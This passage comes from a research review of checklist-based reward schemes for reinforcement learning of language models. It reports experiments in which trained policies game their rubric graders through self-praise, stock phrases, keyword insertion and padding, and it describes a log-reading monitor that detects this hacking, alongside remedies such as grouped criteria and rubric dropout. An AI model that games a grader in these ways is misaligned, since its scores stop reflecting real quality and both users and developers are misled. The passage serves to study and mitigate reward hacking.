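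The size of the bonus mainly affected when hacking began. On HealthBench, hacking with the favoured phrase began at step 133 for a bonus of 0.3, step 91 for 0.5, and step 70 for 1.0. But the share of answers using the rigid layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. These results bear on the argument that a checklist limits the reward from any one exploit. A smaller reward does seem to delay discovery, but even the smallest bonus here was equal to three criteria out of ten, so the experiment doesn't show how long a policy would take to find an exploit worth only one.

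Self-praise appeared late but did the most damage. The policy trained with that bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained on the clean reward. The harm didn't always show up on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. Among the policies trained on VerInstruct, the one that praised itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, and the one trained on the clean reward scored 8.5.

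Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking without seeing the clean score. In five of the six runs, its best version placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the reference point. A simpler monitor that read samples from each step separately raised no alarm in three of the runs. All the runs used one small policy, and each had only one planted bias. Because the bonus is added to the total, the same experiment would work with a judge that gives an overall score.

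### Is a checklist harder to hack than an overall score?

Chen and colleagues say rubrics resist reward hacking because they break the score into separate criteria. A fair test would train the same policy on the same prompts with the same judge, once on the sum of the yes/no verdicts and once on an overall score, while a reference judge tracked true quality in both runs. A search of the preprint literature found no such test. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a policy on an overall score. Ikezogwo and colleagues used one judge for both designs in their virtual try-on experiment, but they counted errors in the trained models' images instead of tracking how far the reward diverged from true quality.

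*Chasing the Tail* offers a looser comparison on medical prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that gave each answer a single score and was fitted to GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers. This policy won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger model and scored 30.4% on HealthBench. A policy trained on GPT-4.1's first-draft criteria did slightly worse, at 21.7% and 30.0%. A policy trained on criteria that GPT-4.1 had revised after comparing several pairs of excellent, varied answers reached 34.4% and 35.1%. The advantage over the single score came from improving the criteria, not simply from using a checklist.

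These are final scores, and the two designs also used different judges and different data. Zhang and colleagues tracked quality over longer training only for the checklists. Quality rose and then fell, and the revised criteria delayed the decline until late in the run.

Their mathematical analysis suggests where to look for hacking under either design. Suppose u is an answer's rank by proxy reward among everything the untrained policy might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from that policy, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to

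$$e^{u/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the top-ranked answer gets 148 times as much weight as the median one, so scoring mistakes hardly matter among poor answers but can ruin the result among the best ones.

First-draft checklists were least accurate when comparing strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as wrong. Revising the criteria raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9%. In one medical case, two strong answers both scored 18 out of 20 until the revised checklist added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them got credit for.

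## Experiments that keep the criteria and change how the verdicts are combined

Another way to repair a checklist reward is to keep the criteria and change the rule that combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the closest controlled test of this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts, most with 20 to 30 criteria each, and did three runs for each version of the reward.

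The researchers scored the trained policies on two measures. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians and kept out of training. They measure whether an answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both measures, while a model from another family supplied the training reward.

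| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same wording, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Overall score from a judge that reads the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (full method) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
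| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the resulting policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. The other ways of combining the criteria did better on both measures, but every trained variant in this table scored below the untrained model on appropriateness.

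ProRubric, the researchers' own method, uses a language model before training to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. The model rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. An answer receives the group's total weight if it meets everything in the paragraph, and nothing otherwise. Grouping the original criteria word for word produced 8.9 points of ProRubric's 10.8-point improvement. Removing the failure clauses reduced the improvement by 2.3 points, which is within the spread between runs.

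The overall score matched ProRubric without grouping the criteria. Its three runs also varied least, at 36.6, 36.7 and 36.8, while ProRubric's ranged from 34.5 to 39.8. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the overall score reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the sum 29.5. In the medical experiment of Gunjal and colleagues, a judge that read the criteria together also produced a better policy than summed verdicts. The judge saw the criteria in both experiments, so neither result is evidence for an overall score given without them.

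The comparison changes slightly more than the rule for combining verdicts. In the grouped versions, the judge returned one verdict per group, so the question put to it also changed. Computing each group's verdict from the original separate verdicts would have isolated the effect of the rule.

Halving the length limit barely helped, so the researchers conclude that length is not the cause. But the test doesn't fully rule length out, because those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning. A moderate penalty widened the gap between the two designs. Under that penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

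The measured damage varied by judge. The sum lost 28 points of appropriateness under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 under GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge. All three judges scored the alternatives above the sum, but they ranked the alternatives differently. When judges compared whole answers without seeing the criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

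### What each rule pays for

Let p_i be the chance that the policy's answer meets criterion i, and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is the sum of w_i p_i, divided by W. Raising p_i therefore pays at a fixed rate:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

The rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet. With equal weights, a reminder to rest receives as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care, and a policy can usually learn the reminder sooner.

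Now suppose that criterion i belongs to a group with total weight W_k, and that the answer earns this weight only by meeting the whole group. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the rate becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. A criterion now pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds.

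In the headache example, suppose the criteria for warning signs, rest and no false statements form one group, and the painkiller criterion is in a group of its own. The rates below are based on invented probabilities for the policy.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Rate under the sum | Rate under grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 20% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Rest | 90% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Nothing false | 80% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
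| Painkiller | 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The warning signs now count for more than four times as much as rest, because they are usually the only thing missing from the group. Answer A, which omits the painkiller, still scores 0.75, while answer B, which omits the warning signs, drops to 0.25.

This result depends on the grouping. If the warning signs are grouped with "nothing false", and rest with the painkiller, A and B both earn 0.5 and tie again. ProRubric adds up the group scores, so an answer can still make up for failing one group by passing another. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method sorted 32 criteria into four groups worth 233 points. Recognising the emergency was worth 59 points and discussing possible causes 118. An answer that never sent the user to urgent care could still earn 75% of the reward.

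The formula predicts that a policy trained on a sum will neglect hard criteria, and the results of Yazdani and colleagues are consistent with this. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, a policy trained with their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than one trained on the sum, well above its average gain on all criteria.

### Testing the incentive before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the incentive without training a policy. It takes the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edits them to imitate what trained policies do, and records the change in reward. The figures below are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

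| Edit | Sum | Groups, same wording | Overall score with list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, inserting a name into the answer adds 7.3 points and deleting the most important advice subtracts 0.9, so an answer that does both gains points overall. Grouping removes the gain from naming. The needless test lowers the score only a little under the sum or the verbatim groups, because no criterion forbids it. ProRubric penalises it through the failure clauses. The judge giving an overall score penalised it nearly as much without such a clause, which fits the idea that an overall score can reflect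 faults nobody listed.

Deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under each of the four rewards. For the grouped versions, the formula suggests that this happens when an answer from the untrained policy already fails another criterion in the group, so the group gives no reward with or without the advice. Requiring all the criteria in a group to be met discourages omitting the key advice only once the policy can meet the others.

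### The price of all-or-nothing credit

A rule that gives credit only for complete success leaves many answers with the same reward. When ProRubric merged all its criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sets that GRPO compares, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness held up, but coverage fell to 33.5. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to individual words, explains that requiring every criterion gives a weak model too few successes to learn from, while rewarding the fraction met allows ties like the one between answers A and B.

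Requiring every criterion in a group to pass may not be necessary to avoid the problems of adding up separate scores. ProRubric did about as well when the judge graded each group from 0 to 3. None of the better rewards in this experiment scored every criterion separately and added up the results.

*AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction-following, kept a separate verdict for each criterion and changed only the formula that combined them. Before training, Llama 4 Maverick satisfied every instruction in 51.4% of test prompts. Rewarding only complete success raised this to 58.1%, and rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to 53.6%. The test counts only complete successes, which favours the first reward. Even so, the fractional reward scored higher on instructions carried over from earlier turns, at 64.4% against 56.4%. The paper also reports 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two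 rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, so it may have done worst of the three.

### Domains where the sum does less harm

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical comparison in three other domains. It scored answers to 200 prompts in each domain on four general qualities, including directness and lack of repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

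| Domain | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under the plain sum, and the researchers don't know why. In science, grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered only 2.6 points in the one run they report, and the overall score recovered between 0.5 and 3.2 points. Just naming an item rarely earned reward in science, because the criteria asked for derivations, but the policy still earned reward for adding correct, unrequested material. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric.

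Grouping does worse than summing when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a scholarly question, ProRubric scored 61.1 and summing scored 62.9.

### Credit that depends on other credit

Some criteria apply only if another criterion is met. Suppose the headache rubric also had a criterion for giving the correct dose of the painkiller. If the verdicts are summed, an answer that recommends an unsuitable drug at its correct dose would earn that point. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this false credit propagation. It affects penalties too. For example, an answer that recommends no drug could lose points for omitting a warning about side effects. The error comes from counting a verdict whose precondition isn't met, so it can occur even if the judge is right about every criterion.

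Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each prompt before training. The judge gives each criterion a score p_i between 0 and 1, and the method reduces it according to the adjusted scores q_j of the criteria it depends on:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The factor λ sets how much credit a criterion keeps if its precondition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that must hold for the criterion to apply. If the judge scores the dose 0.9 and the drug's suitability 0.1, and the prerequisite is strong, the dose counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, whereas hard gating would reduce it to zero.

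Lv and colleagues trained two small policies three times with each rule, using the same criteria and judge, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

A graph with randomly rewired dependencies did slightly worse than the sum on the medical benchmark, so reducing some of the scores doesn't by itself explain the gain. People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

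Hard gating did worse than the sum here, whereas all-or-nothing groups did better in the ProRubric experiment. The difference may come from how the judge works. In hard gating, one mistaken "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. On cases that people had labelled, hard gating kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. ProRubric's judge assesses a group as a whole, so separate errors don't compound in this way.

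Lv and colleagues also wrote the preconditions into the criteria and then used an ordinary sum. This raised the average for the two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR with the original wording reached 73.3. Rewording the criteria therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement.

### Making a sum work like "and"

An earlier method gets a similar effect by transforming the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They call an answer good on a property if it would beat a reference answer, and replace each raw score r_i with the logarithm of that probability:

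$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements of the properties are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

Their example compares an answer that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw scores have the same total, so training on them favours neither answer. After the transformation, the chances of being good on both properties are 81% and 45%, and training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

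Under this rule, the reward for a small improvement in a property is proportional to 1/p, so improving the weakest property always raises the total most. Unlike an all-or-nothing group, the transformed sum still rewards progress on one property when the answer fails another. However, it needs graded scores, because a flat "no" counts as zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Policies trained on the transformed sum improved on both properties together more often than policies trained on the best weighted sum of raw scores. The advantage was already visible when the policies had moved little from their starting point, where reward hacking is rare. This suggests that requiring both properties helped, apart from any effect on reward hacking. The experiment used only two properties, so it provides little evidence about thirty criteria, but it shows that a logical "and" can also combine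 several overall scores.

Graded scores can also help when they are simply added. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used a judge's confidence in each yes/no answer as the score. Adding these scores ranked all the answers correctly in 75.3% of groups on one dataset. Rounding each score to yes or no before adding reduced this to 31.4%, because rounding creates many ties. But a very confident verdict can outweigh several others, so the paper's method clips extreme scores and keeps the rest of the scale. This method ranked answers better than the other rules the paper tested.

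### Missing criteria or summation?

Mahmoud and colleagues had already found that policies can satisfy a rubric while their answers get worse, and they blamed what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same problem to summing the verdicts. Both studies took their medical criteria from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics, so the two explanations concern much the same material.

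Mahmoud and colleagues never varied the criteria or the rule for combining them, so their evidence is correlational. They propose reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones as the next experiments. Any reward that adds up points for what an answer includes could produce the same pattern of longer, worse answers.

The later study did test interventions, and its cleanest result is the verbatim grouping, which recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without adding a criterion. The other two successes are harder to attribute to one cause, because both make up for some omissions in the criteria as well as replacing the sum of verdicts. ProRubric's failure clauses add requirements missing from the original list, and a judge giving an overall score can mark down padding that no criterion mentions.

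In an appendix to the same study, the researchers tested the rival explanation by adding one criterion to every rubric that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Overall score with list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

These are appropriateness scores, and the untrained model scored 54.1. Under the plain sum, adding one criterion helped almost as much as regrouping all the original ones. Changing the combination rule still gained 9 to 10 points after that criterion was added, so the gains from the two changes mostly add up.

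The added criterion had the advantages of requiring nearly the same thing as the physicians' test and carrying as much weight as an average ProRubric group (between a sixth and a third of the total). In practice, it largely penalized extra material. The judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, in 82% after an edit added rubric terms, and in only 57% after an edit deleted the key sentence.

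Summing scores and omitting criteria are also connected problems, because a sum rewards every addition that meets a criterion and an incomplete list doesn't penalize the resulting clutter. Even with fixes for both problems, ProRubric's answers averaged 9,200 characters, three times the length of the untrained model's, and appropriateness remained about 10 points below its starting level.

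## Experiments with criteria that stay fixed or change as the model learns

In most experiments so far, the criteria stayed fixed throughout training, while the answers they scored changed a great deal. Fixed criteria can become less useful in two ways. Nearly every answer may come to pass, so the criteria no longer separate good answers from better ones. The policy may also learn a shortcut for satisfying a criterion, and every later training step then rewards that shortcut.

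### When every answer passes

Suppose that late in training the policy writes eight answers to the headache question, and GRPO compares them on the four equally weighted criteria.

| Verdicts on the eight answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two omit the warning signs | two at 0.75, six at 1.00 | two at −1.73, six at +0.58 |
| All pass everything | eight at 1.00 | eight at 0 |
| All deserve to pass, but the judge wrongly fails one on one criterion | one at 0.75, seven at 1.00 | one at −2.65, seven at +0.38 |

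When all eight answers pass, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer opens with a clear list of six warning signs and another mentions two in its last line. A single mistaken verdict is worse, because the whole update then comes from that mistake.

Saturation is common. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 32,653 groups of eight answers. All eight answers had the same score in 24.5% of the groups, even though their system was revising its criteria during training. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the ties rarely came from prompts that were too hard.

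As a model trains, yes/no verdicts may stop separating better answers from worse ones sooner than graded scores do. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored answers from a small model before and after 120 steps of training on fixed, prompt-specific criteria. With a yes/no checklist, the share of groups in which all answers tied rose from 18.8% to 53.1%. With graded scores, it fell from 50.0% to 34.4%. However, the graded scores started with far more ties, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 groups.

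Even when the rewards differ, the difference may be misleading. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on frozen criteria and compared its rewards with the choices of a reference judge that saw no rubric. The rewards gave the same order as the judge for 38.4% of answer pairs and the opposite order for 19.8%. They tied for 27.6% and differed for the remaining 14.2%, which the judge considered equal.

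### A shortcut that keeps paying

Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, the policy earns credit for this habit on thousands of prompts, regardless of what the summary contains.

To see how far such habits go, they trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each and science prompts with about 27. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to test prompts, which had their own separate criteria. The medical test prompts came from the hard part of HealthBench and the science ones from ResearchQA. The reference judge couldn't supply the reward because it costs about twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

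For the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, the reference judge's and training judge's scores both rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference judge's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600. Late in training, the policy earned 98% of the available points on its medical training prompts and 95% on its science prompts, so both kinds of staleness were present at once.

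At step 600, the training judge passed 41.5% of the medical test criteria and 43.4% of the science criteria that the reference judge rejected. The training judge rarely rejected criteria that the reference judge passed (2.5% for medical and 0.1% for science). Many answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

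Frozen criteria don't always lead to a late decline. Mahmoud and colleagues saw almost none on HealthBench when a stricter judge applied criteria that were also frozen. Frozen criteria give the policy a stable target, but a lenient judge makes it much easier for the policy to meet them without giving a better answer.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, computes the reward at each training step from a random subset of each prompt's criteria. It usually drops 30% or 50% of them, always keeps at least three, and leaves their wording unchanged. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls, and developers can still log the score on the full list.

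The code scores all answers to a prompt on the same selection of criteria. In the headache example, answer A omits the painkiller and answer B omits the warning signs. If the code dropped the painkiller criterion for A and the warning-signs criterion for B, both would score 1.00 because each would skip the only criterion it failed. With a shared selection, dropping the painkiller criterion gives A 1.00 and B 0.67, while dropping the warning-signs criterion reverses the scores.

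Those two selections are equally likely, so A and B still tie on average. More generally, before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies every expected advantage by 1 − f, which changes no ranking. What dropout adds is noise. For answer i, if the code drops each criterion independently, the variance of that noise is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

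where δ is the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer leads its group by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, all with a weight of 1. With half the criteria dropped, each has an expected lead of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second.

A trick that works on one criterion therefore produces a noisier signal than a broad improvement does, so the model learns it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It would explain a slower decline better than no decline at all, because the trick still raises the reward on average.

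The experiments did show a slower decline. The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
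| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped, and still 16.4 with 50% dropped. When the researchers continued the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data, the policies with dropout stayed ahead of those without it.

The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues repeated the medical run that trained the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The repeat scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the table and 23.2 without dropout. Chance could therefore explain any of the medical differences. The largest science policy gained 6.4 and 7.0 points, well above the 3.1-point difference between the two medical runs.

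Stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the best checkpoint of the largest science policy scored 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. In medicine, the best checkpoints scored 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't run a reference judge often enough to find the best checkpoint.

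The benefit was greatest on criteria that ask for substance. In science, dropping half the list raised the share of comparison criteria met at step 600 from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share for criteria asking for examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. In medicine, attention to the user's context rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, but communication hardly changed.

### Near-duplicates and reweighting

Randomly dropping criteria works poorly when several of them reward the same behaviour. One medical rubric asked for the age at which a common elbow injury in small children is most frequent. The first criterion required the answer to give the peak as between 2 and 3 years, and another required "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence. If the code drops each with a probability of 50%, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same behaviour.

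Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording in advance and drops each group as a unit. With about half of the criteria dropped, it scored 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than ordinary dropout in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in medicine. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher, so the science results are again the better evidence.

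A method called POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving less weight to saturated criteria and more to those whose verdicts vary most within a group of answers. In Yang and colleagues' test on the largest medical policy, it averaged 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 of the run with unchanged weights.

They suggest that the criteria whose verdicts vary most are often the ones the policy is learning to game. While a trick is spreading, some answers in a group contain it and others don't, so the affected criterion looks informative. A method meant to fix saturation can therefore make the trick spread faster. The result is only suggestive, since the difference is smaller than the gap between the repeated runs above. Their version of POW3R also lacked the original's smoothing over time and balancing across categories of criteria.

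### Writing new criteria during training

Dropping or reweighting criteria can't add anything that the list omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical remedy was to keep updating the proxy as circumstances change. Several systems now attempt this by having language models write new criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) covers general and scientific questions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Two other such systems are RACE, by Chen and colleagues, and EvoRS, by Li and colleagues.

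| System | When the criteria can change | Who writes them | Result with frozen criteria | Result with changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Every step | o3-mini | Baseline: human-written lists | Up to 8% better |
| DR Tulu | Every step | GPT-4.1 | Baseline: its own initial lists | Up to 2 points higher |
| RACE | When enough groups saturate | The model in training | 70.1 to 71.1 | 73.0 |
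| EvoRS, writing | Every five steps | GPT-5.4 | 56.3 and 56.5 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, role-play | Every five steps | GPT-5.4 | 59.9 and 60.0 | 65.7 |

In **Online Rubrics Elicitation**, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers for each prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. It lists differences that the existing criteria don't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates. The remaining criteria, about eight per prompt, are added to the human-written list for that training step only.

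In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks until comparing them produces a criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some unlisted ones with weights w_I. Let g_U be the average update under the true reward and g_R the one under the list. Then

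$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the total size of the missing weights. If blood thinners and brevity were the only things missing from the headache rubric and mattered equally, adding a criterion for blood thinners would halve the bound. But the bound assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that each new criterion belongs to the true reward with the right weight, so it doesn't account for the damage from a bad criterion.

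On held-out prompts with fixed criteria, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better when trained with the changing lists than with the human-written lists or a judge's overall score. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria, because the changing lists also contained criteria from o3-mini that the frozen lists lacked.

**DR Tulu** gives the model that writes the criteria, GPT-4.1, more information by showing it all the answers to a prompt and the documents that the policy found. GPT-4.1 writes positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise. The code then deletes any of these new criteria on which all answers tie and keeps those whose verdicts vary most, up to a limit. The initial criteria stay in use throughout.

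Like POW3R's, this selection rule favours criteria that separate the current answers. DR Tulu can also add a penalty when a trick appears, which may be why the same principle did no visible harm. DR Tulu's lead over the frozen initial lists grew during training.

The content of the initial list mattered about as much as updating it. In a separate test with frozen lists, policies averaged 54.8 after 500 steps with one general set of instructions for the judge, 55.6 with lists written from the prompt alone, and 56.7 with lists written after a web search. The model writing the criteria didn't need to be strong. The policy scored 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it reached 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and judged answers, and 59.6 with the GPT models.

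**RACE** changes its criteria only when scores saturate. A small frozen judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives each answer a single score. A group of answers counts as saturated if its average score is high and the standard deviation is at most 0.06. When a running average of the share of saturated groups passes a threshold, initially 40%, the policy stops training on answers and trains to write rubrics instead. Once its rubric writing stops improving, it returns to training on answers.

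The timing of switches between the two roles seems to matter. With a fixed schedule, the average on eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge was 71.3, compared with 73.0 for RACE and barely above the best frozen list. But RACE also excludes groups with nearly tied scores from the policy's updates, and without that filter its average dropped to 70.8. A frozen list could use the same filter, but Chen and colleagues report no test of this. They also took the baseline results from earlier work.

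The policy trained with the Skywork reward model averaged only 63.5 on the same tests, although the reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 49.2 for RACE's criteria and judge.

Every five steps in **EvoRS**, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and rewards, looks for a fault, and proposes several revisions to the reward. A revision may reword criteria, but it may also replace graded scores with yes/no checks or penalties, or change how the scores combine. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower a graded average, whereas a penalty can remove most of the reward. The system rescores the same answers under each proposal and keeps the current reward if none is an improvement.

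Changing the criteria alone did not help much in these experiments. When Li and colleagues restricted EvoRS to changing the criteria, the role-play score fell from 65.7 to 61.2, close to the untrained model's 60.9. Their version of DR Tulu's method scored 59.6 on role-play and 56.2 on writing, slightly below the scores for both frozen lists.

### Better criteria or changing criteria?

A list of criteria that changes during training may help because it suits each stage, or because the final list is better than the original. Wu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by training a new policy from the start on the final list from one of their runs, keeping that list fixed.

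| Test | Initial list, frozen | Final list, frozen | List that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench | 33.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| InfoBench | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| WritingBench | 57.1 | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The frozen final list of criteria kept at least 70% of the gain on all seven tests, and all of it on HealthBench. In these experiments, most of the gain came from better criteria, which were found by watching a policy train.

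EvoRS gave the opposite result. A policy trained from the start on its final reward system scored 60.6 on role-play, 5.1 points below the policy whose reward changed during training, and 0.7 points lower on writing. The final system included scoring rules and penalties chosen for faults in answers from late in training, so it may have worked poorly early in training. Wu and colleagues revised only the criteria and their weights, which may transfer better between stages.

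The comparison with the most repeated training runs favours changing the criteria during training. Wang and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds and tested it on five outside benchmarks, four of which did not use the training judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.9 with fixed criteria, and 46.2 and 46.5 with two methods that rewrite them, one of which was Wu and colleagues'. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.4, 53.5 and 53.8 respectively. The standard deviation across seeds was below one point. Wang and colleagues' own system, HarnessRL, averaged 49.8 with the smaller policy and 57.3 with the larger one, but it also changes which prompts the policy trains on and gives it temporary hints.

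### Repairing the list before training

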